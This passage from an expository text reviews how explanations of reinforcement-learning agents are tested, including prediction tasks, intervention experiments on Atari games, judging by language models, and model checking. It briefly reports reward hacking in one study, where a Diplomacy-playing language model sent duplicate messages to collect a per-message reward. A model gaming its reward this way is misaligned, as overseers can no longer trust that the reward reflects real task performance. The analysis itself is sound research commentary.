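A more direct way to check whether an explanation describes a particular agent is to give it to a person or a language model and ask what that agent will do in episodes the explanation's writer never saw. Researchers call this property simulatability. The score is the improvement over what the reader could predict anyway:

$$\text{Gain} = \text{Accuracy with the explanation} - \text{Accuracy without it}$$

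The subtraction matters because much behaviour is easy to guess. Suppose the short-sighted Unlock agent moves forward on 70% of its steps. A reader who always answers "forward" is right 70% of the time without an explanation. Learning that the agent follows the right-hand wall might add only a few percentage points on a random sample of steps. But at steps where the agent is about to turn away from a wall, the same explanation could raise accuracy from 50% to nearly 100%. The test is most informative at steps where rival explanations predict different actions.

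### Choosing what the reader has to predict

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation, not just how highly they rate it. The table lists four prediction tasks they propose, plus the identification task from SySLLM's user study.

| Task | What the reader predicts | What it can miss |
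|---|---|---|
| Next action | The agent's next move or moves | The long-term goal, and anything hidden by one very common action |
| Goal | Which of several goals the agent has | How the agent pursues the goal |
| Sub-goal | What the agent will try to do over the next few steps | Hard to score, because nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | Which change to the situation would change the action | Little, but some explanations contain the answer |
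| Agent identification | Which of several agents the explanation describes | Strategy, if the agents also differ in skill |

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tried the goal task with 100 people. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a moment from a game with one of four types of explanation, then chose which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

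| Explanation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Text stating the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The two text explanations did even worse than these averages suggest. The description of expected rewards worked well only for the agent that tried to lose a life (50.5% accuracy). Only that agent had negative rewards, so the minus sign identified it. Accuracy averaged about 30% for the other three goals.

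When the agent was trying to stay alive, people who read the next-action text identified its goal correctly 46.5% of the time. But they tended to answer "survive" for any agent, and did so about 32% of the time when it was wrong. The text therefore seems to have raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points, not the 21 that a comparison with guessing would suggest. Readers who said they were very confident after reading it were right only 20.8% of the time.

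Another weakness of the goal task is that its official right answer is the reward the agent trained on. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of going for the coin, so an accurate explanation of it would lead readers to an answer scored as wrong.

### Predicting the next move

In the search-and-rescue experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 predict each agent's next action from the explanation it had written. They paid particular attention to moves that fitted both the rescue policy and the search policy but would be followed by different moves under each. When the agent was following the search policy, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 90% of these cases if its explanation came from the decision tree, 5% if it came from raw states and actions, and 30% if GPT-4 had no record of the agent's behaviour. Under the rescue policy,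 all three figures were between 80% and 85%, so a good explanation made a large difference only when the agent did something GPT-4 would not have predicted anyway.

The decision-tree explanations did badly in one situation, when an agent following the rescue policy was about to reach its current goal. GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly from them only 40% of the time, compared with 75% for explanations from raw states. The decision-tree explanations had identified the strategy and the goal correctly every time, but the next action depended on the goal that came afterwards. A low score for predicting next actions therefore doesn't show that an explanation of the current action is wrong.

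The 29 participants predicted an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. Their odds of being right (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 4.0 times as high with a decision-tree explanation as with none, and 14.2 times as high as with an explanation from raw states. If half of the participants' unaided predictions were right, these ratios would correspond to an accuracy of 80% with decision-tree explanations and 22% with raw-state explanations. The raw-state explanations apparently made participants' predictions less accurate than no explanation did, yet participants showed no significant preference between the two types.

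### Training a model to write predictive explanations

If prediction is the test, researchers can also train a language model to pass it. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, did this for several tasks, including a combat game based on StarCraft. The explainer receives four consecutive time steps from the record of one unit, with the last action missing, and writes an analysis of the situation. Other language models then read the analysis and give each possible action a probability. In its simplest form, the reward for sentence $k$ is how much that sentence raises the probability of the action $a$ that the unit really took:

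$$r_k = p(a \mid \text{sentences } 1 \text{ to } k) - p(a \mid \text{sentences } 1 \text{ to } k-1)$$

These rewards add up to the total rise in probability from the first sentence to the last. The readers are an imperfect substitute for people, so the researchers trained another network on the readers' correct predictions and used that network's scores as the rewards.

GPT-4o identified the unit's action 76.4% of the time after reading the finished explanations. Its accuracy was 64.0% with explanations from an explainer trained directly on the readers' scores and 58.2% with those from one that had only learned to imitate sample explanations.

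Hiding the action from the explainer prevents it from restating the action, but the explainer must then predict what the unit will do before justifying it. One sample explanation in the paper, for example, ends by recommending a move to the east. The 76.4% accuracy therefore largely measures how well the explainer predicts. When the researchers masked any explicit mention of the action, accuracy fell only to 74.3%, so GPT-4o could usually infer the action from the rest of the text. The main results compare explainers with one another, but calculating the gain from an explanation would also require GPT-4o's accuracy with the game record alone.

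The human test is even less relevant to agents. It used maths problems, where the "decision" was the correct answer. Participants reached that answer 89.2% of the time with the new explanations and 63.5% with the best alternative. This shows that the explainer explains maths well, but the test involved no agent, so it couldn't check whether the explainer describes an agent's behaviour correctly.

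### Explaining how a Diplomacy player changed

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the prediction test to explanations of how an agent changes during training. The agent was Qwen3-235B, a language model learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory by negotiating, forming alliances and betraying one another. The researchers studied 6,400 trajectories from two training runs of 25 steps each. Performance improved in one run and stalled in the other.

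The explanations were hypotheses about what became more or less common during training. Some came from a language-model summariser. Gemini 2.5 Flash cut each trajectory from about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 10,000, then summarised the summaries from each training step. Claude Opus 4.5 read the results and proposed 14 hypotheses, including that the agent increasingly attacked Germany.

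The other hypotheses came from a sparse autoencoder. When a language model reads a token, it represents it internally as a list of numbers, $x$. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts this list into a much longer one, $z$, in which almost every entry is zero:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

$W$ and $b$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct $x$ from $z$ using as few non-zero entries of $z$ as possible. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as royal titles.

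Yan and colleagues used an existing autoencoder with about 262,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 3 model. They had Gemma read the transcripts, looked for features that became more or less active as training went on, and had a language model describe them. The features therefore describe the text the Diplomacy agent produced, not what happened inside the agent's own network. Many were uninformative on their own, so a language model combined related ones into groups. For example, features for "empire" and royal titles went into a group about adopting an imperial persona.

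### Early or late in training?

Three developers of the Diplomacy training environment rated whether each hypothesis was worth exploring (helpfulness) and whether they could easily apply it to new examples (interpretability). In a prediction test, language models then read two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and decided which came later. They did this both with and without the hypothesis.

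| Source of hypotheses | Helpfulness | Interpretability | Significant in the prediction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 |
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 |

The experts found the summariser's hypotheses the most helpful, but these did worst in the prediction test. (Even 3 of 14 may be generous. The paper lists three of the summariser's hypotheses as examples, and none has a p-value below 0.6.)

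However, the test put the summariser at a disadvantage because an excerpt of 250 tokens is only about 0.5% of a trajectory. One of the summariser's hypotheses was that the agent became less likely to collapse in the first few years of the game, which such a short excerpt can hardly show. A poor result leaves a hypothesis like this untested rather than refuted.

The results for grouped features have a more serious problem, which comes from how the researchers chose the excerpts. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share $p_E$ of early excerpts and $p_L$ of late ones. A judge who has read that the behaviour increases picks the excerpt that shows it, and guesses if both or neither do. With randomly chosen excerpts, the judge's accuracy is

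$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_L - p_E}{2}$$

If both excerpts were chosen at random, the judge would do no better than chance when the behaviour was equally common early and late in training and the hypothesis was therefore false. Yan and colleagues chose only one at random. To test a hypothesis that a behaviour increased, they paired a random early excerpt with a late excerpt picked because it showed the behaviour. This makes $p_L$ equal to 1 in the formula, however rare the behaviour was late in training. If the behaviour appeared in 5% of excerpts throughout, the judge would be right 97.5% of the time. The opposite hypothesis, that the behaviour decreased, would pass just as easily, because the researchers would then have picked an early excerpt that showed it.

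The researchers compared the two ways of choosing excerpts. For the summariser's hypotheses, the average gain in accuracy was 8.3 percentage points with both methods. For features, it fell only from 8.0 to 7.0. This is reassuring, but they gave no separate figure for the groups, which had by far the best results. The three groups listed as examples gained 44 to 53 points, about what this selection could produce by itself.

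The trends may still be true. The better evidence for them is the correlation between features and training steps, which keyword counts confirmed for imperial language. But the excerpts came from the same training run as the hypotheses, so the test can't show whether another run would develop the same habits.

### Do the hypotheses help people?

Yan and colleagues gave a similar test to 32 volunteers, using 12 hypotheses from grouped features and 6 from the summariser. Each volunteer judged five pairs of excerpts without a hypothesis and the same pairs with one. Accuracy was above the baseline for 7 of the 12 grouped-feature hypotheses and 1 of the 6 from the summariser. The best hypothesis was that the agent increasingly used phrases like "my territory" to claim land. Volunteers who read it were right every time, compared with a baseline of 48%.

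The samples are small. If half of the 277 answers came with a hypothesis, each hypothesis received about eight, which gives a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Hypotheses with no effect would land above the baseline about half the time, so 7 of 12 is no evidence that grouped features help people in general. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, which is more variation than chance would usually produce, so some hypotheses probably helped and others misled. Differences in difficulty between pairs could also explain some of the variation, because the published gains all imply the same 48% baseline instead of a separate one for each hypothesis's pairs.

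The three hypotheses about behaviours that declined during training had low accuracies of 0%, 20% and 25%. Volunteers may have looked for the excerpt that showed the behaviour and chosen it as the later one, when the hypothesis implied it was the earlier one. If so, the hypotheses could be true but confusingly worded. This would be easy to check by rewording them, for example from "errors decrease" to "the excerpt with fewer errors is probably later".

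A different problem is that rare behaviours are difficult to test even when the trend is real. One hypothesis was that the agent increasingly negotiated in foreign languages, but several of the pairs contained no foreign language, and accuracy was only 20%. By the formula above, if a behaviour rises from 0% to 10% of excerpts, a perfect reader gains only five percentage points from knowing about it, and detecting that gain takes well over a thousand answers. Longer excerpts would help, because a behaviour that is rare in 250 tokens may be common in a whole game. A checker could also count how often the behaviour occurs early and late, without using a reader.

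### What the hypotheses added to the reward

The Diplomacy study also found behaviour that showed up in the reward late or not at all. The two training runs had similar rewards until step 9, but from step 6 a simple classifier using 20 features could usually tell which run a trajectory came from. Most of the difference came from one feature, which responded to the command that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful run learned to use that command correctly.

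A researcher watching that feature could have spotted the problem three steps before it appeared in the reward. However, Yan and colleagues looked for the difference after they knew which run had failed. Any two training runs may come to differ in ways a classifier can detect, so a detectable difference does not necessarily mean that one will fail. A fair test would fix the feature and a threshold in advance, then check whether they predict failure in new runs. Counting uses of the command directly might work just as well.

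In the successful run, the agent also learned to send duplicate messages. It earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases, so 50 messages earned as much as gaining a supply centre, one of the territories that players compete for. Late in training it also began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. A separate count using text patterns confirmed both trends. Yan and colleagues suggest that the habit spread from rewarded messages to a similar action without a reward. This is plausible, but one run can't show that the message reward caused the duplicate diary entries.

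Finally, the researchers used the hypotheses as advice. An untrained version of Qwen3 played France in ten games with the standard instructions and ten with a longer prompt listing ten behaviours. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, or about 14%. The paper reports this as statistically significant, with $t = 2.91$ and $p = 0.006$, but the published figures do not give that result. With standard deviations of 2.24 and 8.06 and $n$ games in each group, the statistic is

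$$t = \frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{(8.06^2 + 2.24^2)/n}}$$

This is 2.06 for ten games per group and 2.91 for twenty. Either the researchers ran twice as many games as they describe, or they used the total number of games as the size of each group. The appendix gives no other count. With ten games per group, the p-value is about 0.05, or 0.07 if the test allows for unequal spreads. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence is borderline.

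The longer prompt also made scores much less consistent. If they followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the games with the advice would have scored below the average for games without it.

Even a clear improvement would not show that the hypotheses caused it. The prompt included three excerpts from the trained agent's play for each behaviour, so the untrained model could have learned from these 30 excerpts rather than the descriptions. Some excerpts don't fit their headings. One under "Calculated Risk-Taking" reads "Priority: secure safe moves, avoid early conflict". Yan and colleagues say all ten behaviours came from grouped features, but two closely match hypotheses from the summariser. Useful controls would be a prompt of the same length with excerpts but no descriptions, and another with general advice about Diplomacy.

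### When language models do the judging

Human readers are slow and expensive, so most of these experiments rely partly or entirely on language models. This can be circular if the same model, or a similar one, also writes the explanations. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 made predictions from its own explanations. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1-mini to write the sample explanations and GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, to judge the results. A model may be better than a person at interpreting text from a similar model, or may share that model's assumptions about what an agent is likely to do.

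Prediction tests are less circular than ratings because they check a judge's answers against the agent's recorded behaviour, regardless of whether the judge likes the explanation. However, a judge can predict correctly without using the explanation, so it is hard to know how much the explanation helped.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models acting as judges could often predict the output of text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, without seeing an explanation. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a judge that always gave the correct category would match it only 50% of the time. On several data sets, judges given no explanation or examples matched it more than 70% of the time, so they must have repeated at least 40% of its mistakes.

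Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly, and the quality of the explanations seemed to matter little. In one task, the classifier sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation listed words like "Dentistry" and "teeth" as signs of a dentist. Another listed words like "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs that the person was not a dentist, which seems much less helpful. Judges' average score was 0.712 with either explanation.

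Hiding the category names forces the judge to use the explanation, but it also creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues wrote sham explanations that revealed which hidden label stood for which category but nothing about how the classifier worked, and these beat every real explanation method. Explanations of agents can give away answers in the same way, as the minus sign did in Ms. Pac-Man.

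Using judges from several companies doesn't remove these shortcuts. Yan and colleagues used judges from three model families. The judges' agreement on the early-or-late test rose from 0.04 without a hypothesis to 0.61 with one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three judges who read the same hint will tend to give the same answer whether or not the hint is true, so this rise doesn't show that the hypotheses provide a genuine signal, though Yan and colleagues interpret it as evidence that they do.

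Poché and colleagues recommend testing more cases where the classifier makes mistakes and including a sham explanation as a baseline. Both would work for agents. A language model with knowledge of StarCraft can predict many of a competent agent's moves without an explanation, so the most useful test cases are the agent's errors and odd habits. Another agent's explanation would also be a good baseline, as in the swapped-summary control.

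### Right predictions for the wrong reason

An explanation can also pass a fair prediction test and still be partly false. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often GPT-4's explanations contained made-up information and how well GPT-4 predicted the next action from them. If an explanation is right that the engineer is heading for an unexplored room but includes a made-up victim there, the prediction will still be right. The researchers argue that an explanation need only be faithful enough to be useful, much as people predict what a pet will do without an accurate theory of its mind. That standard is reasonable for everyday prediction, but not for finding the cause of a fault.

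Features from sparse autoencoders are especially likely to predict without explaining. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that many features that seemed to detect reasoning were better explained as detecting language that often accompanies reasoning. In the Diplomacy study, imperial titles are a good sign that an excerpt comes from late in training, but they may have nothing to do with why the agent scores more points.

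In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help to predict the effect of a change, which depends more directly on causes. In one example, the language model Gemma misread a short program that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. When they renamed these "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts.

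The researchers collected many such changes and asked another language model to predict which ones would alter the original model's behaviour. None of the three tools it was given for reading the original model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, improved its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the thing that changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the change altered behaviour.

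Other explanations have done better on this kind of test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, for every language model tested, the model's explanations of its own answers helped predict how it would answer related questions. Results depend on the explanation's source and the choice of questions, so a good result for one system is weak evidence about another.

Testing a prediction about the effect of a change also requires making the change and recording what happens. For instance, to find out whether imperial titles help the Diplomacy agent, researchers could remove them from its messages and replay the games.

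## Changing the environment and checking against exact ground truth

In the Atari game Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the two tend to be at about the same height. An agent could therefore return the ball by watching either one. Ordinary games are poor evidence about which it watches, because both explanations predict nearly the same moves. If someone freezes the opponent's paddle while the ball is approaching the agent, an agent that watches the ball should play as well as before, while one that watches the paddle should start to miss.

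Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built this version of the game for *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They also describe earlier research in which agents' scores fell when researchers hid the opponent or changed its behaviour. Saliency maps for Pong agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer could easily have concluded that the agents were tracking the ball.

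Freezing the paddle is an intervention, a deliberate change that separates two things that normally go together. Moving the goal in the seven-cell corridor is another, because it separates "go right" from "go to the goal". A well-chosen intervention gives a large likelihood ratio, so a few episodes may be enough to tell two explanations apart.

A checker could test the right-wall claim about the short-sighted Unlock agent by comparing its success rate with the key in the middle of a ten-by-ten room and with the key next to a wall. An agent that starts beside a wall and only follows the walls would never see a key in the middle, so its success rate there should be zero, but it should nearly always succeed when the key is next to a wall. An agent that wanders until it sees a key should sometimes find it in either place.

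### What researchers read into saliency maps

Testing explanations of agents by changing the game goes back at least to *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019). At the time, researchers often used saliency maps to explain how agents play Atari games. One method of making these maps blurs a patch of the screen, measures how much the network's output changes, and repeats this for the other patches. This is a small intervention that changes only pixels, but people used the maps to support claims about aiming, avoiding and planning.

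Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims based on saliency maps. All 46 described the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also gave an explanation for its behaviour. Only three came with further evidence. In one case, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside a route from its training. The agent ignored the pellet and carried on with its usual moves.

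Other claims were hard to test. One was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues doubt that any experiment could refute this, although a checker could at least measure whether the agent shoots at divers as readily as at enemies.

They recommend writing every such claim in a standard form:

$$X \text{ is salient} \Rightarrow \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ resulting in } B$$

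Here $X$ is a set of things on the screen, $R$ is what the agent has learned to recognise or use, and $B$ is the behaviour that follows. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall of bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. A popular claim was that agents aim for this tunnel. In the standard form, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore steers the ball there.

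To test a claim, the experimenter changes the game and leaves the relevant concept intact. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three types of change:

| Type of change | Pixels | Game state | Relevant concept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for people to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Same | Mirroring the whole position |
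| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes | Moving the agent somewhere else |

An agent that recognises tunnels should also respond to a mirrored tunnel, because it is still a tunnel. A fat-hand change alters more than the experimenter intended, which makes the result hard to interpret.

### Tunnels, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues ran their experiments in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set any part of the game's state. In Breakout, they shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not produce a mirrored saliency map. The map therefore depended on where the tunnel was as well as whether there was one.

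This weakens the saliency map as evidence that the agent aims, but the agent may still be aiming. The experiment measured only the map, not where the agent sent the ball. A direct test would move the tunnel and count how often the ball goes through it.

The next experiment measured behaviour in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. One explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was in its route. The researchers changed only the displayed number. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it at one value, or made it count down from 3,000. They measured 50 runs of up to 1,000 steps for each change.

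The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, and the size of the loss depended on the change. The displayed score therefore affected how the agent played. The saliency map correctly indicated this, but it looked much the same under all four changes, so it could not have shown which ones would hurt performance.

(The main text reports that only one of the four correlations between changes in reward and changes in saliency was statistically significant. In the appendix, three of the four are. But the p-values treat 1,000 consecutive steps as independent, and even the strongest correlation, 0.27, is weak.)

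The last experiment concerned Amidar's enemies, which seemed more salient when they were close to the player. Atrey and colleagues compared each enemy's distance with its saliency in ordinary play, then moved enemies closer or further away. They report finding no correlation with any of their three types of map. For the maps made by blurring, however, their appendix contains a more interesting result. A negative number means that closer enemies were more salient:

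| Enemy | Correlation in ordinary play | Correlation when researchers moved the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

All five correlations are statistically significant in ordinary play, but when the researchers moved each enemy, only the first enemy's correlation was significant. People who thought nearby enemies were more salient had seen a real pattern, but distance mostly did not cause it. The cause may have been something correlated with distance, such as the part of the board where enemies and player tend to meet. The experiment did not test whether the agent avoids enemies.

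Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for confirming them. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) later compared computationally how faithful different maps are for Atari agents, and its authors believed they were the first to do so.

### Measuring success before and after a change

Outcome metrics become much more informative when a checker measures them both before and after a change. If $m(\pi, E)$ is the success rate or reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $E$, and $E'$ is the changed environment, the quantity of interest is

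$$\Delta = m(\pi, E') - m(\pi, E)$$

Two agents with the same score in the original environment can have very different values of $\Delta$. In Amidar, the drop in reward was the evidence that the displayed score mattered.

A drop in performance may also mean that the new task is harder, so Blüml and colleagues concentrated on changes that make games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars, which should make the game trivial for an agent that waits for a gap in the traffic. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of 33 games, most of them simplifications.

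They also tested people, who practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. People's scores rose in 13 of 15 games, mostly by a lot. The agents' scores fell in most games, and even the most robust standard type of agent, IMPALA, lost more than half of its performance in 10 games.

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated. Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often agents fail at easier games in general. The people also had more practice by the time they reached the variation, while the agents had stopped learning. Still, the average score of every type of agent fell on a broader set of about 30 variations.

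Human scores are particularly useful for interpreting the Ms. Pac-Man results. *HackAtari* (2024) reports that agents did worse after researchers rearranged the walls, and attributes this to agents following a remembered route instead of learning to navigate. But people's scores also fell when the maze changed. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players may have been tired, or may have learned safe routes themselves. A lower score alone therefore doesn't establish that the agents were following a remembered route, though that explanation may well be right, since their scores fell far more than people's did.

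A drop in performance can also mean that an unfamiliar screen confused the network. A Pong agent that has never seen a motionless opponent might play badly for that reason, even if it normally watches the ball. A better test is to predict the direction of the change. If the agent watches the opponent's paddle, holding that paddle near the top of the screen should draw the agent's own paddle upwards wherever the ball is, which would not be expected from confusion alone.

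Another safeguard is to try several versions of the same change. Karvonen and colleagues found that a language model misread a short program because of the names "max" and "min". Changing the names to "a" and "b" suppressed the error, as did "multiplier" and "offset", but "upper" and "lower" still produced it, so renaming alone was not enough. When the researchers built a test from many such experiments, they counted an edit as affecting the behaviour only if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less. They excluded edits that fell in between. With 30 responses before and after each edit, an edit with no real effect would almost never produce a 50-point difference.

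### Impossible situations and agents with memory

Some changes create situations that could never arise in a real game, such as an Amidar score that counts down from 3,000. The agent's reaction to that score is evidence about how its network works, but perhaps not about how the agent normally plays. Changing the layout avoids this problem if the game could have generated the new layout.

Agents with memory are also harder to test by changing the environment. If a checker moves an enemy halfway through an episode, the agent still remembers the enemy's old position. After several changes, its behaviour may depend on all of them. Atrey and colleagues tested agents without long-term memory, and warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents that have it. A checker can make the change before the episode starts, or restore both the environment and the agent's history before each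 new test.

Restoring the history is easier with language-model agents, because their memory is mostly the text of the conversation so far. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this to test explanations of why agents fail. Its agents issue refunds, send emails and correct stock records in a simulated back office. Another language model reads a complete failed run and names one step and the action the agent should have taken there. The system repeats the run up to that step, checks that every observation matches the original, substitutes the new action, and lets the same agent continue from there five times.

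The agent might have recovered anyway, so the system also runs five continuations from the same step with the agent's original action. If the agent succeeds $n_1$ times out of five with the replacement and $n_0$ times out of five with its original action, the score in percentage points is

$$100 \times \frac{n_1 - n_0}{5}$$

The control matters because continuing from a random step with the original action led to success 27.7% of the time, even though all the original runs had failed.

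In one example, an agent paid the right refunds but sent the customer an incomplete email. Seven models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead diagnosed the error one step earlier and changed the amount of the last refund. This lowered the agent's success from three in five continuations with the original amount to none.

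Grok 4.7 scored highest across 62 failures, at 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63), but the differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. Scoring the models by whether they chose the same step as the others would have changed the order noticeably, moving GPT-6 Astra from eighth to first.

A successful repair doesn't prove that the model understood the failure, though. In the hardest tasks, some of the information was in images, such as a handwritten delivery date. Two models that can't read images still scored about 42 and 39 points on those tasks. They could often help just by making the agent open an image it had skipped, which didn't require reading the image themselves.

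### Disguising the task from the explainer

Researchers can also change what the explainer sees without changing the agent. A language model asked why an agent crashed in Lunar Lander was probably trained on a lot of text about the game, and might describe a typical crash instead of the one in the log.

Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (August 2026) with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama 3.2. They collected 44 failures from Lunar Lander and 47 from Frozen Lake, a gridworld where the agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. The models received the last two states and the last action for Frozen Lake, and the last 50 steps for Lunar Lander, including the craft's position, speed and angle. The researchers then disguised Lunar Lander by removing its name and reversing how the prompt presented the state.

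GPT-5 judged all the explanations on six qualities, including correctness, helpfulness and conciseness. It judged correctness by comparing each explanation with one written by a person. Overall quality held steady or rose slightly under the disguise, but the explanations became more concise and followed the instructions better, which masked changes in correctness. Correctness fell for the explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 and rose for those from DeepSeek-R1. Correctness matters much more than style for finding out whether explanations come from the data.

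Using GPT-5 as the only judge is a weakness, especially when it scores its own explanations. One of the researchers read all the judged explanations and found the scores mostly reliable, but no second person read them. If GPT-5 scores its own explanations too highly, comparisons between models are suspect. The fall in GPT-5's own correctness under the disguise is more trustworthy, because a constant bias would raise its scores equally in both conditions.

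The fall is consistent with the researchers' suggestion that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 rely on memory. But removing the game's name also removes legitimate help, because a model can use the name to work out what the numbers mean and read the log correctly. The researchers also acknowledge that the change may not have disguised the game well enough, since a model could still recognise the same eight numbers in reverse.

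In a better test, relying on memory would produce the wrong answer. Researchers could swap the effects of the left and right engines, state this in the prompt, and collect new crashes. An explanation based on the log would correctly identify the engine that tipped the craft over, while one based on memory would identify the other.

### Computing the right answer for every state

In a small environment, software can calculate exact answers to many questions, so nobody has to judge the explanations by eye. Model checking starts from a complete description of the environment, which lists every state, every action and the probability of each possible next state. From this it calculates the best achievable chance of ever reaching the goal:

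$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

$P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $V$ is 1 at the goal and 0 in states from which the goal can't be reached. A similar calculation gives each state's danger, the lowest achievable chance of ending up somewhere unsafe.

Gross and Spieker used these values to grade language models. Their questions cover the best and worst actions, which of two states is safer, whether a state is a dead end, and whether every successful run must pass through it. One sample prompt describes a five-by-five grid with an exit at (4,4), a trap at (2,3) and the agent at (1,3). The model has to rank the agent's four moves from best to worst.

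Suppose the first number counts rows from the top and the ice is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. The trap is directly below the agent, and an agent that enters it cannot leave. From every other square, a careful agent can always avoid the trap and eventually reach the exit.

| Move | Chance of falling into the trap at once | Chance of eventually reaching the exit |
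|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 1.0 |
| Left | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Down | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The correct ranking is up, then left and right in either order, then down. The prompt includes a sample reply, "right, down, up, left", only to illustrate the format. That ranking would be wrong here because it puts down, the most dangerous move, second.

Going up is best even though it leads away from the exit, because the calculation has no time limit. An agent that earns more for finishing quickly might sensibly go right. The exact answer therefore applies only to the problem as the researchers defined it.

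Gross and Spieker tested three models in seven environments, picking states where the questions were likely to be hard. The first column of scores gives their results, averaged over all environments:

| Model | Published score | Score without eight doubtful results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Random answers | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 | 0.50 |

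The second column leaves out two types of question in four of the environments: which of two states is safer, and which is more promising. Even the random answers scored exactly 0 or 1 on these, which would be very unlikely with 20 questions, so each result probably rests on one or two questions. Each still counted as much as a full set. Without them, the smallest model scores slightly above random answers instead of below. It also scores about the same as random answers when the researchers pick states at random (0.55 against 0.54). The other two models are clearly better than chance either way.

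Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the well-known puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, but only 0.59 on a scheduling task. Familiarity with the puzzle may have helped, although the model also scored 0.90 on less famous delivery and stock-trading tasks.

These questions are about the environment and the best action, not any agent's reasons, so a model could answer them all correctly and still describe a clumsy agent as if it played perfectly.

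The same software can analyse a fixed policy. Replacing the best action in the formula with the agent's own choice gives that agent's true success rate, without sampling error. In a world as small as Unlock, a checker could also calculate the exact probability that the agent ever turns right at a wall. Gross and Spieker describe such queries but did not run them. The answers would settle many claims about what an agent does, but not claims about why it does it, because two different explanations can imply the same action in every state.

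### Checking an agent's notes against a permission ledger

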